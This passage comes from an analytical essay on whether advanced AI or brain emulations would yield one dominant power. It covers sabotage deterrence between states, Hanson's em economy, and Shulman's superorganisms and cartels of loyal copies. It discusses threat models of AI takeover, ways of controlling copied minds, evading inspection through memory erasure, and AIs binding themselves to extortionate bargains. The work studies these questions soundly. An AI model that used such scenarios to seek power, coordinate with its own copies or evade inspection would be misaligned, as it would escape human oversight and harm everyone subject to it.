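Forethought finds copying the most convincing objection. American AI companies would earn most by directing workers and machines that already exist, and most of those are abroad. An AI might teach a German factory to build advanced robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. To preserve its lead, the American government would have to forbid many profitable sales by its own companies. Forethought thinks this would take an unusually coordinated effort, perhaps by allies that extended today's export controls on AI chips, or by a small group that had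 seized power in the United States.

Kokotajlo disagreed in the comments, arguing that German engineers would still need months or years to work out how an American product was made, and that by then it would be obsolete. He thought even Israel might outgrow the world if it had a six-month lead and there were no war or embargo. The reply was that Germany could use AI too, and that AI which speeds up invention should speed up copying at least as much.

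So a lot depends on whether followers can use AI nearly as good as the leader's. The short lags of open models suggest that they can at present, but in a very fast takeoff a six-month-old model might be too outdated to compete. Computing power also matters, and Kokotajlo dropped a version of the Israeli example in which the United States had more than ten times Israel's computing power because he expected the Americans to catch up quickly.

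A single company would find all this much harder. Forethought imagines one with a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of factories, machines and other physical capital, against about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. To overtake the rest within nine months, its capital would have to double every month:

$1 trillion × 2^9 = $512 trillion

Forethought estimated that soon after human-level AI arrived, capital would take about a year to double. At that rate, the nine months would become almost nine years, even if nobody else's capital grew. Forethought later came to see faster doubling as more plausible, because the company's AI might by then be far better than human-level.

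A temporary lead might become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources in space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. But a country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of those resources, unless being first allowed it to take nearly all of them.

### Whether rivals would stop the leader first

Other countries would have strong reasons to intervene. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before it let that rival gain an insurmountable advantage. They propose a system of deterrence based on this threat, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each state would hold back from pursuing superintelligence because it expected the others to disable any attempt.

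Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that sabotage is feasible because AI development depends on enormous data centres and fragile supply chains, and most laboratories have lax security. They also say that states could treat a bid for dominance through superintelligence as an act of war, which is close to what Hanson told Yudkowsky in 2008. In 2023, according to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, Yudkowsky himself called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

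Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI deterrence is not like nuclear deterrence. As Hendrycks and Khoja describe the argument, retaliation would be less reliable and a victim might not know who had attacked it. Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage with a lead of only months. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor a known attacker, because it works by stopping a project in advance. They add that self-improving AI could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one.

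The incentives are a harder problem for MAIM. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or rivals sabotage it, so racing is no worse than stopping if the attack comes and may be far better if it doesn't. Hendrycks and Khoja attribute versions of this objection to Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND and to David Abecassis of MIRI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that rivals could escalate further, and that the state would have to spend money on protecting its project that could have gone into research. Those extra costs might slow a determined state but would not necessarily stop it.

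Better protection could also make matters worse. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) warns that if projects became very hard to sabotage without military strikes, the threat of such strikes would be the only deterrent left, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable.

Between nuclear powers, a strike could easily do more harm than it prevented. Suppose a government thinks an attack has a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war, and regards domination by its rival as half as bad as such a war. If the attack were certain to stop the project, it would be worth the risk only if the rival otherwise had more than a 20% chance of gaining dominance. If the attack had only a 50% chance of working, the rival's chance would have to be more than 40%. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make an attack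 less likely. But opinion could change quickly if a rival's AI were plainly improving itself, and the United States did risk nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba.

Rivals would also have to notice in time. Abecassis worried that self-improvement might take only days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja expect months to years. Companies already withhold much of the evidence about how far AI is speeding up their research, so a foreign government might find out too late or attack because of a false alarm.

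In any case, the leader might not gain the power its rivals feared. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. If Fearon is right, a country with a much larger economy and far better AI still could not safely conquer a nuclear-armed rival, and would lack a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. Rendall and colleagues think a superintelligence's abilities are very hard to predict, and warn that even an unfounded fear of a disarming attack could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

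## An economy of emulated minds

Hanson criticized the idea of a single winner and, from 1994 onwards, described an alternative in which machines do nearly all the work and power stays divided. The workers in this world are *emulations*, or "ems". Each is software that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to think and work as that person would.

### Scan, model, run

Hanson's 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity* describes how a person's brain could be emulated. Technicians would first scan the brain in enough detail to record the position and type of every part of every neuron, including the synapses that connect it to other neurons. They would also need a model of how each type of part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. A large computer would then run these models together, connected in the same way as the parts in the scan. If the scan and the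 models were accurate enough, the program would respond to the world as the original person would.

Emulating a brain would not require understanding how it produces thought. Hanson (1994), in *IF UPLOADS COME FIRST*, compared emulation to moving a program onto a new kind of computer, which programmers can do without knowing how the program works, as long as they know the language it is written in. He left open whether an em would feel anything. His argument required only that an em would act like the original, because it could then do the original's job.

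Economists care about emulated minds because labour is the scarcest resource in a modern economy. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, whereas Hanson put manufacturing at less than a tenth of American output, so even a vastly better way of making goods would have a limited effect. Skilled workers also take decades to raise and train, but a company could copy an emulated engineer like any other file, and each copy would start with all the engineer's experience. Hanson guessed that the first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less.

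### From the first em to a new economy

In "Emulations Go Foom", a post of 22 November 2008 in Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson tried to work out whether the first group to build an em could take over the world. He first considered when investors would fund an attempt. The exclusive right to make ems that cost less than most human workers would be worth many trillions of dollars, so society might gain from a trillion-dollar project with only a 1% chance of success. But Hanson thought that investors would keep only a small part of that gain, and that nobody who controls a trillion dollars would believe the sales pitch. He expected serious attempts to start when a project with those odds cost less than a billion dollars, at which point dozens of groups would try. If 50 groups each had an independent 1% chance, the chance of at least one success would be about 40%.

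Most of these projects would run out of money within a decade, and the others would learn from their failures. Eventually one group would produce an em that was clearly sane and cooperative, though probably too expensive to be worth hiring. The news would attract enormous investment to its rivals. Hanson couldn't think of many different ways to emulate a brain, so he expected the rivals to be using similar methods already and need little retooling. He doubted the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

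The leader would then try to make its em cheaper by taking shortcuts in the simulation, checking after each one that the em stayed sane. Hanson expected costs to fall quickly by several factors of ten and then much more slowly. A few insights would bring large savings, but most of the progress would come from many small ones.

Some group would start selling ems once they cost much less than human workers in some profession. Selling would increase the risk of leaks, but Hanson thought the revenue would be almost irresistible. Regulators and customers might still take months or years to accept the new workers, and firms would have to reorganise around them, which would give competitors time to catch up. Different groups might therefore be the first to make an em, the first to sell one and the first to make ems very cheap.

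Ems would then work on improving ems and computer chips, and economic growth would accelerate to a new, steady rate. The leader's shareholders might be trillions of dollars richer than anyone else, and a leading country might dominate the world as much as Britain once did. But Hanson could not see how the leader would get far enough ahead to take over unless there was a strong world government or a powerful cartel.

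The outcome stays multipolar in this scenario because the projects use similar methods, costs fall through many small improvements, and the leader sells its ems before it has finished improving them. The last assumption is probably the weakest. Carl Shulman objected that a leader could keep its ems and build a cartel out of loyal copies.

A year is also a long lead in an economy that grows as fast as Hanson forecasts. If the leader began with 1,000 affordable ems and doubled their number every month, it would have about four million by the time its rivals had any. Hanson's account is more plausible if ems stay too expensive to multiply for most of that year, but he gives no strong reason to think they would.

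Yudkowsky doubted that engineers could make ems a thousand times cheaper without learning enough about the brain to make them smarter too. Hanson answered that the savings were measured against the first em, which would probably be far more detailed than necessary. That reply seems reasonable, because engineers could find out by trial and error which details to leave out, without learning how to design a better mind. The reply would not cover savings from reorganising how the em thinks, which Hanson expected some groups to attempt later.

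### Where a sudden jump is plausible

Hanson's main argument against a local intelligence explosion does not apply to emulated minds (ems). He held that a broadly capable system needs thousands of good modules, too many for one project to invent, but an em project would copy them all from a brain. Hanson set the em case aside in his 2014 post on Overcoming Bias, where he distinguished creating intelligence from moving a lot of it at once from people to machines.

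In the same post Hanson conceded that a sudden gain was plausible for ems, because an almost-working em is not very useful. Most software, by contrast, starts earning money long before it is finished. An emulated lawyer with a small error in how it regulates its emotions might be unable to work at all, and in 1994 he expected such failed emulations to go mad or try to kill themselves. A project could therefore spend years on ems that nobody would hire and then suddenly have one that could do a person's whole job.

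How much ems would disrupt the economy depends on which of the necessary technologies arrives last. If it is computing power, the first em will be very expensive, and ems will enter the labour market gradually, starting with the best-paid jobs. If it is the models of neurons, powerful computers will already be cheap, and the first working em could undercut most workers almost at once. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson expected fast enough computers and scanners within a few decades and thought the models might well take longer. His forecast therefore suggests the more abrupt change, which is hard to reconcile with the expensive first em in "Emulations Go Foom".

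### How copying lowers wages

In his 1994 paper, Hanson used the example of a contract lawyer who becomes an em to explain how copying affects wages. She does not mind whether more people like her exist, and she would agree to be copied if the copy could earn enough to make its life worth living. The copy could even start out with a loan for its own computer and repay it from its fees.

In a later account quoted by Gizmodo, Hanson says the wage for each type of job eventually falls to the cost of the em's hardware, plus a share of the cost of training, plus whatever it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the work.

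Suppose a human contract lawyer charges $100 an hour, a computer that can run an em at human speed costs $2 an hour, and training an em in contract law costs $1 million. A copy that charges $100 earns $98 an hour more than it costs to run, so people will keep paying for more copies. As more lawyers compete, the fee falls. If every copy works for 5,000 hours, training adds $20 an hour to the cost when there are 10 copies but only two cents when there are 10,000. The fee therefore ends up close to $2, and human lawyers have to find other work.

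It doesn't matter if most ems refuse to copy themselves on these terms. One good lawyer who agrees is almost enough, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers might be copies of her. Total wealth could still rise a great deal, because contracts would cost a fiftieth of what they did before.

The example assumes that anyone can rent another computer for $2 an hour. If chip makers couldn't keep up with demand, the price might rise to $50. Ems would then earn about $50 an hour but pay nearly all of it to the computers' owners, so copying can keep workers poor even when their wages look high.

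A group of copies might avoid this by agreeing to limit its own numbers, so Hanson's formula holds only if a second em competes with the first. Governments might limit copying or set a minimum wage, but Hanson thought cheap ems would be so valuable that a black market would defeat any such law unless the authorities enforced it harshly worldwide.

Machines can raise wages as well as lower them. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models an economy in which computers at first take over only the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage. Wages rise because the remaining human jobs become more valuable, but they can fall once computers do most jobs. Hanson's historical example is the car, which raised the pay of machinists and designers and lowered that of saddle makers. Ems would probably reach the second stage quickly, because they would have much the same strengths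 and weaknesses as people and would become competitive in many jobs at about the same time.

### Growth in weeks

Ems should also make the economy grow faster, because firms could produce a trained worker as quickly as a computer. Computer prices have long fallen much faster than the economy has grown, so the cost of a worker would fall just as fast. A bigger computer industry would also find improvements sooner.

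Hanson thought the historical record supported an acceleration of this kind. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted curves to estimates of world output over the past two million years. For most of that time, the estimates come from guesses about population, since nearly everyone lived close to subsistence. His preferred model has three growth modes, and he added the earlier growth of animal brains for comparison.

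| Growth mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode | Next doubling time if that speed-up happened again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times | 2.1 weeks |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 250 times | 1.3 weeks |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times | 2.3 weeks |

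The world economy actually takes about 15 years to double. Hanson explains the difference by saying that the change from farming to industry is slow and still under way. The next change could be much more dramatic. In one of his illustrations, it first becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

These forecasts depend heavily on the choice of curve. Hanson also tried a simpler model, which adds up four modes with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. It fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%, but extrapolating from it in the same way gives a next doubling time of between two and a half weeks and four years. In one test using only data up to 1900, the simpler model predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, which was closer to the actual figure of 37 than the 22-fold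 growth predicted by Hanson's preferred model.

Even his later range of a week to a month seems too narrow. In IEEE Spectrum he derives it from an economy that doubles every 15 years and a speed-up of 60 to 250 times, but those numbers give three weeks to three months. It is hard to conclude much from only three past changes, one of them in the size of animals' brains, except that growth has accelerated enormously before and might do so again.

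Yudkowsky objected to forecasting from past trends at all. A trend is a reliable guide to the future only while its causes stay the same, and he thought machine intelligence would change them. His example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which depends on engineers who think at human speed. If they thought a million times faster, he argued, we should not expect each new generation of chips to take as long as before.

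In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) compares this to a famous mistake about inflation. Economists had noticed that unemployment was lower when inflation was higher, but they had observed this while the American central bank was trying to restrain inflation. When the bank accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers changed their expectations and the relationship shifted. Yudkowsky also complains that people who rely on historical comparisons all choose different ones. Hanson compared the future to farming and industry, the inventor Ray Kurzweil to Moore's law, and someone else to failed prophecies of a new world.

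Hanson replied in 2008 that he saw a quarter to a half chance that the pattern would not continue. His position is therefore more tentative than the figures in weeks suggest. Bostrom says that the case for taking machine intelligence seriously does not depend on such extrapolations.

Yudkowsky thought Hanson's forecast was, if anything, too slow. In an em economy, extra computing power is used to run more minds of the existing kind. Using it to run faster, larger or better-designed minds might achieve more, just as one person can solve problems that no number of chimpanzees could. Hanson replied that every model leaves out important factors and that he had not meant to call these negligible. Yudkowsky accepted this but thought leaving them out would predictably make the forecast too slow.

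That criticism matters for the wider argument because Hanson's picture of many competing powers depends on ems staying roughly as clever as people for some time. If one group learned to make much better minds, the others could fall behind even if they had plenty of ems.

### *The Age of Em*

Hanson's 2016 book assumes that ems arrive before any other human-level AI, and that engineers can copy them and change their speed but make only small changes to how they think. He estimated that his analysis will be useful for at least 30% of future situations if those assumptions hold, and for at least 10% when allowing for the chance that they don't. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander reviewed the book in detail on his blog, Slate Star Codex.

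Employers would copy only the best workers, so most of the trillions of ems would come from a few exceptionally able and hard-working people. All the copies of one person would form a clan. Hanson thought clans were natural units for finance, reproduction, legal liability and political representation. A clan would also know a lot about its members, including which jobs and partners had suited them.

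Most ems would earn barely enough to pay for their computers, but they could live in comfort because virtual food and housing cost almost nothing. Hanson expected them to spend most of their time working. An employer could save a copy of a surgeon who had just woken from a good night's sleep, and start again from that copy whenever the current one got tired. Another em might take a holiday every day and make a thousand copies of itself each morning, which work for 24 hours and are then deleted. Every copy would remember a life of constant leisure, although more than 99.9% of the ems would be at work.

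Many people would regard that deletion as death. Hanson expected ems to mind it less, since others who shared nearly all their memories would survive. Even if only a few people felt this way, employers would copy those few, and their attitude would become normal.

Hanson had discussed a harder case in 2008, in which the training of millions of copies becomes obsolete and they can no longer earn enough to support themselves. He suggested that the owners of their computers might promise them a cheap retirement in a slow virtual world, replace them at different times so that they could not easily organise a revolt, or test them beforehand in simulated rebellions. He did not think these measures would lead to a single totalitarian government, but Shulman thought they could help somebody create one.

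Retirement is cheap because the cost of running an em falls in proportion to its speed. If a year at human speed costs $100, an em with $10 of savings earning 1% interest has ten cents a year to spend. It can live on that indefinitely at a thousandth of human speed, though it will experience only about one week every 20 years.

Most working ems would run much faster than people. At a thousand times human speed, an hour's flight would feel like more than 40 days, so ems would rarely travel and would crowd into extremely dense cities full of computers and cooling pipes. They would also trade less over long distances, because goods could lose most of their value in transit if the economy doubled quickly enough. In his 1994 paper, Hanson calculated that an em with a physical body might be about 7 millimetres tall and think 260 times as fast as a person.

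Distance might not keep these cities politically independent. A message travelling at the speed of light takes about 0.13 seconds to reach the other side of the world and return, which an em running at a thousand times human speed would experience as a little over two minutes. People have governed empires with much slower communications.

The era might last only one or two calendar years, though the fastest ems would experience thousands of years in that time. If the economy doubled every month, it would grow about 17 million times larger in two years. Hanson thought that something else might then replace the em economy, perhaps a far more capable kind of AI. So even if he is right that ems would have no single ruler, their era might delay a singleton by only two years. According to Hanson's 2014 review, Bostrom expected a later explosion in AI software to produce a singleton even if the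 arrival of ems did not.

### What reviewers thought

Alexander liked the book but was unconvinced that ems would come first. Hanson had informally asked experienced AI researchers how far their own fields had come toward human ability in 20 years. They said about 5 to 10% of the way, which he took to mean that success was centuries off. Alexander objected that surveys of hundreds of researchers gave much earlier dates, usually within 50 years. Hanson had not applied the same caution to emulation. He relied on a few enthusiastic futurists and apparently did not ask any neuroscientists.

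Alexander also pointed out that engineers have usually found their own way to solve a problem before they understood how biology solves it. The Wright brothers' plane did not flap its wings, and power stations do not digest fuel the way animals digest food. Events since 2016 have supported him on this point.

In the book, Hanson rejects a local explosion as "suspiciously like a super-villain comic book plot". Alexander thought this was unfair coming from someone who expected ems to replace people across most of the economy within a year or two. The complaint is reasonable, although Hanson objected mainly to the idea that an explosion would happen inside one small project, not to its speed.

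Alexander worried most that competition would fill the economy with workers who could think about nothing except their work. Even if engineers could make only small changes to ems, they could probably suppress sexual desire, reproduce the effects of stimulants without the side effects, or let employers control what their workers find rewarding. Ems without these changes might be unable to compete.

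In *Alexander on Age of Em*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that Alexander had accepted nearly all of the book's main claims, which are about what would happen if cheap ems were the next big change. Hanson said they disagreed only on two side topics on which he claimed less expertise, one of which was how likely that change was. The likelihood may be a side topic for the book, but it matters much more if ems are supposed to show how the future could avoid a single winner.

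Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, criticised the book's philosophy in a reply published by Econlib (2016). He argued that Hanson pretends to avoid the question of whether ems have minds, but tacitly assumes that they are as human as we are. As evidence, he cited how little the book says about biological people, to whom he thought a neutral author would have given half the space. Hanson regarded this as a complaint about language and emphasis. His economic forecasts do not depend on whether ems are conscious, since an unconscious em that worked as well as a conscious one would have the same effect on wages.

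A bigger problem for Hanson's use of the scenario is that he assumes a lot of competition at the outset. As Alexander notes, Hanson often predicts that ems will adopt some practice because it is efficient and less efficient groups will lose out. This is a sensible way to work out what a competitive world would be like, but it can't show that the world would stay competitive. The case for that still rests on the short leads and early sales in "Emulations Go Foom".

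### After language models

In 2008 Hanson guessed that ems would arrive in two to six decades, before AI that people programmed directly. Scientists have made progress on scanning since then. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 500 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, more than 600,000 times as many as the fly's, and its volume is more than a million times that of the piece of mouse cortex.

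The models are a harder problem, as Hanson expected. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but it does not fully show how strongly they affect one another or how those effects change as the animal learns. Biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of a roundworm with 302 neurons in 1986, and almost 40 years later they still could not reproduce all of its behaviour on a computer. They have done better with parts of the fly's brain. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues used a simple simulation built from its wiring to correctly predict many of the neurons involved in tasting and feeding. Even a very good simulation of a fly would be far from an em that could practise law.

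Language models are the first software to do a wide range of skilled work, and their owners can copy them as easily as Hanson imagined copying ems. Much of his argument about wages still applies. Epoch AI similarly argues that AI able to replace people in every kind of work could push wages below subsistence if production also needs scarce inputs that investment cannot quickly increase. An AI may not need even the small reward that would persuade an em to take a job, so the price of its work could fall to the cost of running it.

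A sudden jump is less likely with language models than with ems. Unreliable language models can still draft a letter or suggest a line of code, so companies began selling them years before they could do a whole job. Competitors learned from these products what was possible, and the revenue helped pay for better models. This is closer to the gradual, commercial process that Hanson expected for software in general than to the threshold he conceded for ems.

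But an economy of language models would also lack some of the features that kept power divided in the em economy. Ems would begin as copies of many different people, with their own friends, property and political loyalties, and nobody would know how to redesign them. A developer chooses how to train its language model, and can own and control every copy by never releasing the weights. Developers also replace their models with better ones within months. There may be no long period in which everyone's artificial workers are about as clever as a human, so Yudkowsky's point about better-designed minds is much more serious for language models than for ems.

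Emulation might still happen, perhaps sooner if AI speeds up brain research. Ems would then join an economy that already had plenty of cheap AI workers that could be copied. In Hanson's scenario, an em with up-to-date training can pay for its computer because nothing else does a person's work as cheaply. If an AI could do the same work with a tenth of the computing power, it would drive the wage below what the em needed to keep running.

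## Whether many competitors would merge into one power

An economy of ems could start with many competing firms and states and still end up under one ruler. When Hanson described the em economy in 2008, Carl Shulman immediately raised this possibility in comments and guest posts, which are collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky.

### Copies as a cartel

Cartels tend to break up because each member can gain by cheating the others. Shulman thought copies of carefully chosen people could avoid this. In his scenario, the first project to make affordable ems (emulations of human brains) scans a few clever people who share an ideology and know the relevant science. The project once had only thousands of experts to hire from, but copying gives it millions who all start with the same aims. They buy up computers in several countries, make ems cheaper still, and use their wealth to lobby and make deals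 with governments.

He also described a national version. In it, a government that controls much of the world's computing hardware develops ems in a project like the Manhattan Project and scans only people it trusts. It tests copies exhaustively, destroying some in the process, and regularly replaces working copies with fresh ones from the saved original. Some copies run military robots and others watch the population, so the state no longer has to fear a rebellion. A foreign attack would mean nuclear war, as it would today. The remaining copies do research at thousands or millions of times human speed, until the state can extend its control to the rest of the world.

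Hanson thought firms would mostly want profits, so they would scan people who stayed sane as brain emulations and could earn high wages. Such people were unlikely to be fanatically loyal. He argued that twins fight, ideologues split into factions, and learning to change human nature would take time. He could imagine an economically powerful Stalin running a project to produce such loyalty, but he hoped the world would avoid another Stalin.

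Shulman doubted that governments would leave the decision to firms. He thought ems would push wages below what people need to live on and upset the military balance, and that any American or Chinese president who understood this would nationalise the technology. Even a chief executive who cared only about profit might scan close friends and relatives, because ems that stuck together as a cartel would earn more. It wouldn't take someone like Stalin to do this, since social democrats or libertarians might do it too if they expected someone worse to do it otherwise.

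He answered the point about twins by saying that a project could keep its copies from drifting apart without knowing how to alter human nature. Twins lead separate lives from birth, but a project can restart all its copies from the same saved state every week. Restarting them would not help if the original person were selfish, because two selfish copies would have conflicting interests despite their identical characters. The project would need to copy people who cared more about a cause, or about one another, than about themselves.

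Hanson also doubted that a leading project would gain much by keeping its ems for its own research, since it would give up whatever customers would have paid for their work. If firms gained a lot by supplying themselves, they would join together in huge cooperatives, but breaking up a conglomerate usually makes it more efficient. Shulman replied that only the first project would know how to make affordable ems, and that it might lose this secret by selling them. Hanson's accounting is correct, but the price a customer would pay for an em's work leaves out the value to the project of protecting its monopoly.

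Shulman's most troubling argument was that Hanson's economy might need the kind of control that makes a takeover possible. He imagined a Google server farm running millions of copies of Alice, a programmer whose training has become obsolete. The Alices know that Google will soon delete them because they can't pay for their computers. If they resist, they have numbers and skill, and probably allies among the many other ems who also expect to be deleted. If they don't resist, somebody has found a way to make millions of minds accept their own destruction, and could use the same methods to staff an army.

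This leaves out the possibility that ems would accept deletion but still refuse to conquer anyone. People who lose a house or a job usually obey the law without being devoted to their landlord or employer. But these losses rarely kill people, so their obedience is weak evidence about what the Alices would do.

### Superorganisms

Shulman (2010) turned these comments into a more general argument in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. A superorganism is a group of copied minds that share goals so closely that they act as one agent. Its members will accept being deleted whenever that helps the group.

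The argument assumes that this willingness makes workers far more productive. A superorganism can keep restarting its workers from their most alert state, as the surgeon's employer does in *The Age of Em*. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. The superorganism can also teach a million copies in different ways and keep only those that learned best. Most experiments on an em's software would damage its mind, so an organisation that couldn't delete the failures would struggle to run them.

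Superorganisms would also find it easier to profit from these improvements. A firm that trains an excellent em has to stop others from pirating it and stop the em from copying itself without permission. A superorganism's members would avoid copying themselves because they share its interest in keeping the price of their work high.

The next premise is that some people would agree to live like this. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third of the main group accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer took the opposite view. Shulman admits that the question concerns a person's successor, not another copy living at the same time. But soldiers already risk death for a cause, and a superorganism could start from very few volunteers.

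Superorganisms would then outcompete ordinary ems. Suppose a computer rents for $2 an hour and an ordinary em earns just enough to pay for it. If a superorganism gets twice as much work out of the same computer, it can afford to pay up to $4 and outbid the ordinary em. A country could forbid this, but its economy might then fall behind those of countries that did not. If economies doubled every few weeks, one country could soon have most of the world's economic and military power.

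The last premise concerns war. A surprise attack might destroy a rival completely but provoke retaliation that kills 90% of the attacker's population. That loss would be a catastrophe for a country of individuals who value their own lives, but a superorganism could regard it as a large batch of routine deletions. It would need 3.3 doublings to recover, which would take a little over three months if it doubled monthly. Recovery would be much slower if the retaliation also destroyed its chip factories.

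Shulman concludes that superorganisms would come to make up most of the em population unless a world authority prevented it. He applied the same reasoning to intelligent software in general in a January 2010 talk at Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

Even if Shulman is right, a world of a thousand rival superorganisms would still be multipolar, and perhaps more warlike. So his argument also requires them to combine. He suggests they could police a treaty with joint inspection teams made up of copies from each side. The inspectors could send only short, public messages, and would return to a saved state afterwards, so they couldn't take military secrets home. The superorganisms would have a strong motive to agree, because competition would otherwise force each to keep making risky changes to its own minds.

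In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson accepts that copies with the same training would find it easier to work together, but he expects this to make organisations only somewhat larger. Values are more uniform within one brain than within a family, and within a firm than within a nation. He also thinks people with identical values can still coordinate badly, because even a million equally loyal workers would have to find out what needed doing and who should do it.

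Restarting every em from the same saved mind can also lose useful skills, because ems in different jobs learn different things and there may be no easy way to combine what they have learned. A mind that is best on average may be worse at every job than that job's best specialist. Bostrom answers that a superorganism's members need only share a goal, so it could train one line of copies as accountants and another as engineers. But Hanson doubts that a mind's values are separate from the rest of it. If years of engineering change what an em cares about, someone has to keep checking the engineers' loyalty, which may take a lot of resources.

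A commenter on *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper* pointed out that a large superorganism could tolerate a few rebels too weak to threaten it. States routinely do this, so a superorganism may not need the near-perfect loyalty that Hanson thinks would require giving up too much.

Hanson also thought that property, contracts and trade could deliver most of the benefits. Before its creation, an em could agree to start life with certain resources and to end its life when it could no longer pay. This is a good argument about productivity, because such agreements would let an employer of ordinary ems use saved copies in much the same way. It is weaker when applied to war, since no court can enforce a contract between two great powers.

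### A second transition

In the eleventh chapter of *Superintelligence*, which draws on Shulman's work, Bostrom considered whether a singleton could form later if AI arrived without giving anyone control. He thought it could, through another burst of technical progress, through organisations that outgrow today's limits, or by agreement.

The burst might come when ems (whole brain emulations) doing research invent a self-improving AI much more capable than themselves. Anna Salamon similarly describes emulation as "not a stable resting point" in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman. Hanson also expected the em economy to be short-lived.

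Suppose two projects complete the first transition three days apart, too short a gap for either to dominate. If research then runs a thousand times faster than human research, the three-day lead equals about eight years of human research. At a million times faster, it equals more than 8,000 years. The leader might complete and use the next breakthrough before its rival has started on it.

Bostrom himself saw the weakness in this argument. If spying and copying speed up as much as research does, the extra speed gives the leader no advantage. The leader's advantage depends on how suddenly the new breakthrough arrives compared with everything else that is going on, and the faster the world is already changing, the less sudden any one breakthrough will relatively be. Kokotajlo found the same difficulty in his own argument about short leads.

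Bostrom thought that the winner of a second transition would be more likely to use its advantage than the winner of the first, because it would have superintelligent advice about its options. If its population were digital, it would also have less to fear from retaliation, since it could restore its dead from backups. But its rivals could use their own superintelligent advisers to prepare for this danger, and the leader's computers would still be easier to destroy than its files.

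His argument about organisations is more general than Shulman's. Large firms and states waste effort because their members pursue their own interests, and this limits how big they can usefully become. If developers can give many AIs the same goal, they remove some of this waste, whether or not the AIs are copies of one another. They would only need to know how to give many AIs one goal that is good enough for the purpose, not how to give an AI any goal they liked. If a state used such AIs as its police and army, these forces could be uniformly loyal, which would make the state harder to overthrow but would not by itself make it larger than its neighbours.

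### Unification by treaty

Rival powers might also merge because they would all gain from ending arms races and the competition to claim outer space. Governments today often fail to secure similar gains in arms control and fisheries, so Bostrom asks what would be different after advanced AI arrives.

Inspectors would have better tools, but cheating would also be easier to hide. A group of digital minds could design a weapon without leaving much physical evidence. Reliable lie detectors would help, unless an official ordered the cheating and then had the memory of it erased. States might guard against this by promising to submit their leaders to regular tests, but the tests would have to begin before anyone had made secret arrangements.

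Some treaties also need an enforcer stronger than any member. The members could design one together, perhaps as an AI whose goals they had all inspected. An agency able to overrule every great power on matters of vital security would in effect be a singleton, and everyone would have to trust it. Bostrom thought superintelligent designers would be much more likely than people to get the enforcer's goals right.

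The parties would still have to divide the gains. If two people can make a dollar together but each insists on 60 cents, they make nothing. AIs might be able to bind themselves in ways that people can't, and prove to others that they have done so. If one AI committed first to refusing anything less than 99%, the other would have to choose between 1% and nothing. The other might have protected itself by committing in advance to reject unfair offers, but this also gives an advantage to whoever commits first.

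Bostrom hoped that the parties would settle on some obvious standard of fairness, and he saw no clear reason why bargaining would take long if they were going to agree eventually. That seems too optimistic. If two powers had each made an unbreakable commitment to get 60% of what was being divided, they could never agree, however intelligent they were, and he accepted that the result might be an endless war.

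A treaty could also produce a singleton that looked much like a multipolar world. *Pause at least after unipolarity* predicts that a misaligned AI, a victorious country or a peaceful coalition will establish something like a worldwide monopoly on violence. Its author hopes that countries would keep their sovereignty over everything except military matters and the building of more powerful AI, and hesitates to call this a world government. This arrangement would probably be a singleton under Bostrom's broad definition, but thousands of firms could keep competing within it, much as Hanson describes. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as one power.

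### How copies of today's models behave

Language models are in some ways closer to Shulman's ems than real ems would be. A model normally begins each conversation from the same weights, so the company running it is already restarting copies from a saved state. But these copies can have very different instructions. For example, both sides in a lawsuit can use the same model to draft their letters, and each copy will usually argue for whoever is using it.

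Copies of a model can agree easily when none of them has anything to lose by it. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, put between 24 and 200 copies of one model in a group and repeatedly paired them at random. Each copy in a pair picked a name from a list, and both scored points if they picked the same one. The copies remembered only their own recent games, but the whole group came to use a single name without any leader. A committed minority of altered copies could then move the rest to a different name. A superorganism could use this effect to spread a decision, but so could an enemy that had infiltrated it.

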